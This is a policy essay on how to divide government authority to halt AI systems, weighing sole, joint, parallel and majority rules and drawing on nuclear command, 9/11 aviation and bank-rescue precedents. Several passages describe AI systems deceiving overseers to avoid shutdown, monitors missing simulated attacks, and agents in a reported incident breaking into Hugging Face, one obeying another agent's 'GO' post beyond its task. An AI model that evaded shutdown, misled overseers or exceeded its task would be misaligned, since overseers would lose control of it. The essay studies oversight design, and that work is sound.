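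Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, gives an example of such influence. In excerpts in *READ*, a release from his office, he says that Trump dropped a plan for voluntary government testing of AI models after a few powerful technology executives objected. Kelly was relying on press reports, and Trump's June 2 order did set up voluntary testing. The episode is at most evidence that executives can delay a modest measure. A halt would cost them far more than testing, so they would presumably object much harder.

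A developer would pay officials to keep its own system running, while a competitor or a foreign government might pay them to switch it off. The rule for ordering a halt determines how many officials each would have to bribe.

| Rule | Officials needed to prevent a halt | Officials needed to cause a needless halt |
|---|---|---|
| Sole | 1 | 1 |
| Joint, two officials | 1 | 2 |
| Parallel, two officials | 2 | 1 |
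| Majority, two of three | 2 | 2 |

Joint authority would make it harder to bring about a needless halt through bribery, but a developer that wanted to avoid a halt would need only one official on its side. Only the majority rule in the table requires an outsider to control two people both to cause a halt and to prevent one. Threats work the same way as bribes, and a blackmailer can learn whom to threaten from a law that names the officials.

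The table assumes that the officials are independent of each other. If the president can dismiss all of them, someone who controls the president may not need to control anyone else.

Foreign intelligence services may already take an interest in people who matter to American AI, such as the chief executives of chipmakers. An official who could switch off American AI would be at least as attractive a target. The president might also oppose an official who acted against a large technology company.

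### A halt as punishment

An official can also misuse the power by halting a company for the wrong reasons. Critics suspected that the June order to Anthropic was such a case, because the company and the administration were already fighting. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had gone to court to stop the Defense Department from using its models for every purpose the law allows, which would include large-scale spying on Americans and weapons that kill without human control. Rozenshtein notes that the government had also tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept showing the Pentagon was right to have "kicked" Anthropic out of its building.

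The evidence against Anthropic's model was also thin. The R Street Institute quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had only been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

This doesn't show that officials invented the danger. The warning came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor that stood to lose money if the company suffered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also reports that an official told Axios the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. That account fits the government's claim that the order was a last resort, but it would also fit an attempt to punish the company for refusing. The most likely explanation may be that officials had a real concern and responded more harshly because they disliked the company.

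Mixed motives make misuse hard to prove. An official who wants to hurt a company can wait for a genuine fault, which large AI models have plenty of. Transformer's critical commentary *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asks who gets to "throw a switch like that" and on what evidence, and calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. If the official had needed a second signature, someone else would at least have had to hear the reasons before the models went offline.

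An official might be able to abuse the power to halt AI without giving the order. If a company knows that one person can shut down its main product, that person can demand favors from it in private, and outsiders may never find out.

### When several officials must agree

Requiring officials to agree protects a company from one hostile official but exposes the public to deadlock. The homeland security secretary's job is to protect networks, while the commerce secretary's includes promoting American business. Two honest people in those jobs could read the same evidence and disagree about whether it justified a shutdown. The commerce secretary might be right to oppose one, but the AI system would keep running while they argued.

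Deadlock would be more likely if members of Congress had to approve a halt. In *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, Touchberry (2026) found lawmakers "all over the map" on AI, even within their own parties. A panel of congressional leaders, like the one O'Hanlon suggested for nuclear weapons, could therefore split even if one party held most of the seats.

Officials also protect their territory. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become House speaker in January, had declined to rule out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to preserve their jurisdictions. That dispute was over committee work, and no emergency was forcing a decision. Departments might cooperate better while AI agents were attacking a power company, though each might still insist on leading the response.

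Officials can also fail to act even when they agree. Two flatmates who smell gas may each assume that the other has phoned the gas company. Similarly, if a law names two officials but does not say which of them must start the process, each could wait for the other. This is less of a problem in the nuclear procedure, which starts with the president's order.

Shared decisions also make it harder to know whom to blame. After a missed halt, each official could claim that the other had hesitated. Even a duty to consult could cause this confusion. Giella's article describes the AI Kill Switch Act as authorizing three officials to step in, although the bill lets only the homeland security secretary give the order. If voters believed that three people shared the decision, the secretary could more easily blame the two advisers, who could neither order a halt nor block one.

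A compromised official could exploit all of this by asking for one more test or a better report. Such a request looks responsible, while openly refusing to sign would attract attention. If the agents spread for another day in the meantime, the request has worked as a veto, and nobody can easily tell it from ordinary caution.

### When any one of several officials can act

Parallel authority prevents one official from blocking a halt, but two officials might give conflicting orders even if they agreed that the system was dangerous. One might tell the company to cut every connection at once, while the other told it to leave a few open so that investigators could trace where the agents had gone. Engineers would lose time finding out which order to obey. The government has already pursued policies toward one developer that seem to conflict. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No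 Rules* (2026) mentions that while the Pentagon was trying to keep Anthropic out, the National Security Agency, part of the same department, reportedly had about six of the company's engineers on site to help it use Mythos. The two policies may have covered different uses. But if both offices could issue orders about Mythos, one might want it switched off while the other depended on it.

Every additional official is another person who could misuse the power. Suppose 50 federal inspectors could each order a shutdown alone, and each had a 1 percent chance of abusing this power in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 percent. With two cabinet secretaries, it would be about 2 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why parallel authority suits a very small group better than a large one.

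### When an AI system misleads the officials

Satellites and radars can fail, but they have no goals that a nuclear launch would help or harm. An AI system pursuing a goal its developers did not intend might mislead people if a shutdown would keep it from reaching that goal. It could hide its actions, and people might then fail to halt it. It could leave false traces pointing to another company's system, and people might halt that system instead. It could also try to talk people out of switching it off.

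*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that AI systems are good at persuading people. It compared them with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

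The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants' opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversations did, compared with about 13 points for the AI systems. When 43 of the debaters came back after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, the AI still beat them by about 4 points. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

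In the fourth study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message length and writing speed, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

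Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with unintended goals could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it, but they did not test this. Their participants were volunteers in an online survey who had little to lose, and their AI systems were following instructions to persuade. An official deciding on a halt would have expert staff and no obvious reason to spend 14 minutes talking with the suspect system. Knowledge also seems to help a little, since the AI systems' lead over humans was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less informed ones. A shift of 13 points could tip an undecided person but would probably not reverse a firm conviction.

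When the researchers contacted participants again in September, a median of ten months had passed for those in the policy studies, and the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. That decline would help officials who had months to reconsider, but not someone deciding on a halt within hours, when the effect would still be strong.

The system is more likely to mislead the developer's engineers than the officials, because the engineers may work with it all day and ask it to explain its own behavior. If it convinced them that an alarming log entry was harmless, they would tell the government so in good faith, and the officials could be misled without ever speaking to the system. Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* asked the Trump administration to require off-switches and to ban models with superhuman powers of persuasion.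 A ban might help, but regulators would find it hard to decide which models to ban, because the ability to explain things clearly makes a model useful as well as persuasive.

### Two officials with the same briefing

Whether a second official adds protection depends on what went wrong. A bribe or a grudge affects one person, so a colleague who heard the same briefing could still refuse. But a false briefing misleads everyone who relies on it. If an AI system had deceived the engineers who supplied the facts, a second official's approval would only make the wrong decision look better supported.

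Military commanders face a similar risk with AI tools. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider interviewed Michael Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, and summed up one of the real dangers as "generals over-trusting their dashboards". Officials deciding whether to halt AI could also trust their dashboards too much, and might even have an AI model summarize the evidence. Two offices that used different models would get less protection against error than they expected, since Li and Hai found that models from different families often make the same mistakes.

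A second official would add much more if their information came from a different source. Suppose one secretary relied on the developer's logs and the other on traffic records from the company that ran the network. An AI system would then have to alter both the logs and the traffic records to deceive both officials. The nuclear warning system gets similar protection from using both infrared satellites and radar. But independent evidence would help a single official almost as much, provided that official was honest and examined it.

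### Fast-spreading agents

Imagine that AI agents are copying themselves from one rented server to another. Everyone knows which developer they came from, but its managers want another day to be sure that a shutdown is necessary. The homeland security secretary is convinced of the danger, while the commerce secretary is not.

If the homeland security secretary had sole authority, the halt would happen at once, but if the commerce secretary had it, the agents would keep spreading. Joint authority would also leave them running, because one reluctant official can block the order. A majority rule would let the homeland security secretary seek support from a third official, such as the director of national intelligence. With parallel authority, the secretary who was already convinced could order the halt alone.

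A president who opposed the halt could dismiss that secretary and have a successor lift the order. But the agents would be off in the meantime, and the president would have to take public responsibility for turning them back on. Parallel authority therefore puts more pressure on the person who wants to keep a dangerous system running.

### Ambiguous evidence from one developer

In the second case, a developer reports a six-hour gap in the monitoring records for one of its models. Some of its engineers think a disk failed, and others think the model erased the records. The company's managers, who would lose revenue during a halt, believe the disk failed.

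Under sole authority, the result would depend on whether the official trusted the managers. Parallel authority would probably lead to a halt, since only one of the two officials would have to be alarmed. Two officials who had to agree would probably wait, and three officials deciding by majority would wait unless two of them found the gap suspicious. None of these rules would help anyone find out what had happened to the records. Letting an independent engineer examine the disk that afternoon might do more good than any change in the number of signatures.

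Officials could easily misread events like the November outages at Microsoft and in air travel. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said an investigation had found no cyberattack or coordinated foreign operation, Giella reports. An official with parallel authority who suspected AI agents could have ordered a halt before that investigation finished. Officials who had to agree might have avoided the mistake. But if agents had been responsible, they would have had more time to do damage while the officials investigated.

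### A political opponent's firm

Finally, suppose the founder of an AI company has paid for advertisements attacking the president. A customer then uses the company's model to break into a bank, and the White House wants a halt, although the customer could have done the same with other companies' models.

Sole authority would offer the company little protection, and parallel authority would offer even less, because the president would need only one willing official out of two. Joint authority would at least require both to agree. If both were cabinet members, the president could dismiss one who refused, but the dismissal would be public and would probably make people ask why. A second official whom the president could not dismiss would protect the company much better.

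The same rule would work badly if the company belonged to a friend of the president, because one loyal official could block a halt that the evidence fully justified. At the White House lunch on September 29, Trump sat between Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, according to Business Standard. The seating shows that some of the people a halt would hurt most can speak to the president directly, though it isn't evidence of favoritism. If the second official were independent, joint authority would protect a company from a needless halt, whether the president's friends or enemies wanted it. It would not protect the public if the danger were real and the president's ally refused to sign.

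### Attribution and the second signature

Getting a second official's signature, a delay that often worries opponents of joint authority, would have taken much less time in July 2026 than finding out whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. If a second official had then needed six hours to read the evidence and sign, that would have added about 6 percent to the four days. An official who had followed the investigation from the start could have signed almost as soon as investigators identified the company.

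The June order to Anthropic shows how fast the government can move when it already knows the company. HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. In an emergency like that, or one like the fast-spreading agents, six hours for a second signature could account for most of the delay. A refusal would be worse, because the agents would keep running until someone changed the second official's mind.

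Better monitoring would therefore save time whichever rule Congress chose. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Republican Mike Lawler of New York and Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, would have a federal standards agency develop ways to track AI agents and verify who built and operates them. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also wants lawmakers to require monitoring. Giella reports that Gates thinks the debate about kill switches is premature because AI systems can't yet take over computers and resist being shut down.

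Tracking standards might have shortened the four-day search in July, because OpenAI would have had little reason to hide the identity of agents it was only testing. They would help less against someone who removed the identifying marks, or against an AI system that had learned to do so. In those cases, officials would still have to decide whether to wait until the culprit was identified or halt several companies at once.

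## How could authority be divided so that a halt is quick and still checked?

A law can let one official switch off a system immediately but require several officials to agree before it stays off for a month. It can also set different rules for halting one company's model and halting the whole industry, and name substitutes for officials who can't be reached. Regulators, air traffic managers and nuclear planners have all used similar arrangements.

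### A short halt that expires

One official could have the power to order a three-day halt, but would then have to give reasons to a small panel. The halt would end after three days unless the panel voted to extend it. The official could act as quickly as under sole authority. False halts would be just as common, but any that the panel did not support would last only three days. An official who used the power to punish a company would also have to justify the order to people who might not share the grudge.

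The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, sets no end date for a shutdown order, so the company would have to challenge it. If orders expired after a fixed period, officials who wanted the system to stay off would have to make their case again.

If the investigation is slow or the panel can't agree, a dangerous system comes back on when the three-day order expires. A company could cause this by handing over its records late, so the law should pause the three days while the company withholds them. The law should also forbid the official to issue a new order on the same evidence, because repeated orders could make a short halt permanent.

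The table follows one such halt from alarm to expiry, using invented times. The law in the example lets the homeland security secretary halt one system for 72 hours. Extending the halt requires agreement from two members of a three-person panel outside the department.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 8:00 p.m. | A cloud company reports that AI agents are copying themselves onto its servers, and names their developer |
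| 8:20 p.m. | The secretary has not answered, so the duty officer calls the deputy secretary |
| 9:00 p.m. | The deputy orders the system off and informs the panel |
| 9:30 p.m. | The developer confirms that the system is off |
| Saturday, 3:00 a.m. | The panel and the developer receive the deputy's written reasons |
| Sunday, 9:00 a.m. | The developer replies |
| Monday, 7:00 a.m. | Independent engineers report on the developer's logs and the cloud company's traffic records |
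| Monday, noon | The panel votes |
| Monday, 9:00 p.m. | The halt expires unless two members voted to extend it |

The agents run for 90 minutes after the alarm. If the law required the panel to agree first, and the panel wanted the same evidence, the agents would run for 64 hours. The panel could vote sooner in an emergency, but it would know much less.

A false alarm would cost a developer that earns $20 billion a year at most about $165 million in sales. The law needs to set a new end date for any halt that two members vote to extend, and a test for lifting it early, such as proof that the developer has fixed the fault.

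The developer's engineers would also need a way to confirm that a restart order came from someone entitled to give it, much as the military verifies the president's identity before acting on a launch order. OpenAI reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, one agent paused after recognizing that its plan was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorization.

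### One system or every system

The number of officials who must agree can also depend on how much the order would stop. One official might be able to halt a single system, while a nationwide halt would need several.

Engineers already have tools for halts of different sizes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account. The AI Kill Switch Act also provides for measures short of a shutdown, but it doesn't require more officials to approve larger ones.

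American banking law requires more people to agree to an exceptional measure than to a routine one. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally has to handle the failure in the way that costs its deposit insurance fund least. A systemic-risk exception lets it spend more if the usual method would seriously harm the economy. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend this in writing. The treasury secretary then decides, in consultation with the president.

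Officials used the exception over one weekend in March 2023. California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, a day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. Both boards voted unanimously for the exception. At 6:15 p.m. on Sunday, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly announced that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had approved it after consulting the president. The decision also covered Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day. Silicon Valley Bank's customers could get all their money on Monday morning.

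Shared authority doesn't always end in deadlock, since two boards and a cabinet secretary agreed in little more than two days. But it helped that a single state regulator had already closed the first bank, so nobody could withdraw more money from it while the boards deliberated. It also helped that they knew they had to decide before banks opened on Monday. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about as long as that weekend, so officials who left the agents running until they had finished voting would have prevented very little damage. An AI law could follow the same order as the bank rescue, with one official stopping the immediate harm and a larger group deciding on anything more drastic.

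An official could get around such a law by halting a dozen developers one after another, which would amount to a national halt without anyone else's agreement. Congress could prevent this by requiring a vote once orders cover a second developer. The law would then help less if officials did not know whose agents were responsible, as in July, because they would have to assemble a group to vote while the attack continued.

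### Any official on duty, with an immediate report

On September 11, 2001, officials well below cabinet rank stopped civilian flying across the United States. According to the 9/11 Commission's report, the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. and the second at 9:03. Air traffic managers in Boston soon stopped departures in their region, and at 9:25 the Federal Aviation Administration's command center in Herndon, Virginia, stopped takeoffs nationwide.

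At 9:42 on the morning of September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration's command center learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, who was on his first day as the center's national operations manager, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. The 9/11 Commission called the order unprecedented. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely.

Permission to shoot down an airliner had to come from much higher up. Vice President Dick Cheney's authorization reached the air defense sector responsible for the northeast at 10:31, 28 minutes after the last hijacked plane had crashed. Poor communications also contributed to the delay, and the military often had false information about where the planes were. Still, the difference in authority was sensible. A plane that lands unnecessarily can take off again, so an operations manager could reasonably make that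 decision.

A cabinet member, Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta, made the decision to let flights resume from 11 a.m. on September 13. A halt law could copy this division by letting any one of several officials stop an AI system but requiring a more senior official, or a majority of the group, to restart it.

Sliney had advantages that an official trying to halt AI would lack. Controllers already knew which planes were in the air, could speak to their pilots by radio, and gave them instructions all day. No government office has a similar list of AI systems or a direct line to the people running them.

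If several officials could each order a halt, they would have to tell each other immediately when they did. Otherwise two of them might send a company conflicting instructions, and nobody could correct a mistaken order quickly. They should also report warnings they decide not to act on. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not realize how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected software and let the tests resume, and the attack on Hugging Face began less than a week later.

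An immediate report would shorten a corrupt official's abuse of the power but not prevent it. Reporting would work best with a handful of officials who know each other. With 50 inspectors, the reports could become so frequent that nobody would read them carefully.

### Conditions written in advance

Congress could instead let an official order a halt only after someone else certified that conditions listed in the law had been met. For example, the head of the government's testing center might have to certify only two facts: that a system was running on computers its developer did not control, and that the developer had failed to stop it within two hours.

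If the list is too narrow, officials can't act against a danger nobody foresaw, and if it is too broad, they can halt almost anything. Dwight Eisenhower faced the same problem when he gave his commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him.

The instructions applied only to a major attack, not a border skirmish. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified documents for the National Security Archive, writes that qualifying attacks included a submarine missile launch against the United States and a major assault on an area abroad that large US forces occupied. One provision in the Strategic Air Command version, Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, applied only if an approved procedure had confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States and the commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

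Other provisions were meant to keep the president in control. According to The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a February 1957 draft limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president immediately. The final instructions ended a commander's authority as soon as he could contact the president or a successor. Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* shows that the Atlantic commander had to warn bomber crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets.

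Eisenhower worked on the wording of the instructions himself. At a meeting in June 1958, he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had not shown them to anyone else.

The list still left room for a catastrophe because, as Burr explains, it mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces overseas. If Soviet bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone, the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations but accepted this because he believed the threat would deter any Soviet attack.

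The president still defined what counted as an emergency, but he had left commanders to judge whether one had begun. A commander with bad information might have mistaken a confused battle for a major assault, and the president would have found out too late. A law that let an official halt AI after any "loss of control" would likewise leave that official to judge whether control had been lost, though officials could reverse a mistaken halt.

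The Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that the declassified papers also suggest John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson continued Eisenhower's instructions. A commander's authority would have ended once he could reach the president, but the instructions themselves had no such limit. Congress could avoid this by making any advance permission to halt AI expire after a year or two.

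### When the first official can't be reached

In the invented example, the duty officer called the deputy secretary after 20 minutes. A law could name further substitutes and require the officer to call each in turn, wait a fixed time and record every attempt. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't name substitutes, though the secretary could probably delegate the power in advance.

A dishonest duty officer could let the phone ring once and move on to someone more compliant, so the law should fix the waiting time and require a record. Even when officers are honest, a rule that transfers authority when someone can't be reached can do so much more often than its drafters expect. In Eisenhower's time, the link between Washington and Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii failed for part of every day. During those outages, Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, could have acted alone if an attack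 seemed to have begun. Felt gave similar authority to his subordinates, who often lost contact with Hawaii.

In Britain, only the prime minister can authorize nuclear use, according to the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent*. Gower (2020), a retired rear admiral, describes the back-up communications that should let the prime minister order a launch at any time. If an attack killed or incapacitated both the prime minister and a designated substitute, submarine commanders would turn to a "letter of last resort".

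Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of Britain's four nuclear-armed submarines. Forces News says each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe and, as far as anyone knows, gives one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgment, or put the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. According to the encyclopedia article *Letters of last resort*, the 1983 rule for opening the letter required either an evident nuclear attack or four hours without naval communications. Four hours of silence is easy to verify, but a broken transmitter could also cause it.

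A prime minister who writes "retaliate" controls what the submarine does, but must decide without knowing who attacked, whether the war is over, or whether a strike would achieve anything. If the prime minister leaves the decision to the commander instead, they give up control of the submarine's response too. Eisenhower's commanders knew more about the situation but had more freedom to misjudge it.

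Nobody can review an old letter either. Britain's defence ministry confirmed in 2015 that letters are kept only until new ones replace them. In July 2026 it said it had no documents showing which options prime ministers have, Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*. Secrecy makes sense for deterrence, because an enemy who knew that the prime minister had ordered no retaliation would have less to fear. A halt law doesn't depend on such uncertainty, so the government could publish the conditions for a halt and keep every order for later review.

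Officials could also agree in advance that one person may act. Wellerstein reports that the Soviet Union's Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, could apparently decide as a group to give a military authority command over nuclear weapons. Similarly, an AI panel that saw danger coming could authorize one official to halt any of three named developers during the next week. The official could then act without having to reach the panel's members, who would already have agreed. This would work only if the panel foresaw the emergency, and it might not foresee a sudden attack like the one in July.

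### Halts without a human decision

A company might automate the halt so that it doesn't have to wait for any official. In August 2026, OpenAI said its end goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". On September 2, it told two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI did not give them the logs of the July attack.

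At OpenAI a person still decides whether to halt, but the company's rules favor stopping when staff are unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that check a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detection, so agents could keep running for about an hour after the monitors find a problem.

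OpenAI claims that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved the monitors using what it learned from that attack, so this isn't a fair test of how they would handle a new one. In results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Half the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. A halt that waited for such an alarm would often come too late or not at all.

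Governments have promised not to automate decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

This pledge is weaker than people often assume. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi says he wouldn't call it an agreement, because the two governments only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. The pledge also doesn't rule out AI in other parts of the nuclear system. Chris McGuire, who worked on the American policy, expects AI to improve early warning and wants to reserve only the decision to use the weapons for the president.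 A human could therefore make the final decision after an AI system had selected most of the evidence.

Requiring a human to order a nuclear launch is consistent with letting a program halt an AI test, because the company can restart the test but nobody can recall a missile. AI agents can also spread while staff read an alert, whereas a president who waited could still retaliate with submarines.

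The best argument for automating nuclear launch is deterrence. If a country's weapons would fire even after its leaders had died, an enemy would gain less by killing them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, for this purpose, but by most accounts officers in a bunker normally still had to take the last step.

The American promise of 2022 covers ending nuclear use as well as beginning it, so it does not treat stopping as automatically safe. A program that called off American strikes in the middle of a war could leave the country exposed. Halting AI can also be dangerous, for instance if a hospital depends on the system. Automatic halts are therefore easiest to justify for a company's own tests and training runs, which few outsiders rely on. For a widely used model, a program might safely cut off one suspicious agent, but a person should decide whether to shut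 down the service. No single false reading should be able to trigger a national halt.

Computer chips could also enforce a halt. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid license. If the licenses expired unless officials renewed them, a developer could not keep a system running by ignoring an order. Engineers would first have to make the chips much harder to tamper with, and countries that have access to them would have to cooperate. If two officials had to agree on each renewal, a deadlock would shut a system down, even a harmless one, whereas a deadlock over a halt order would leave a dangerous system running.
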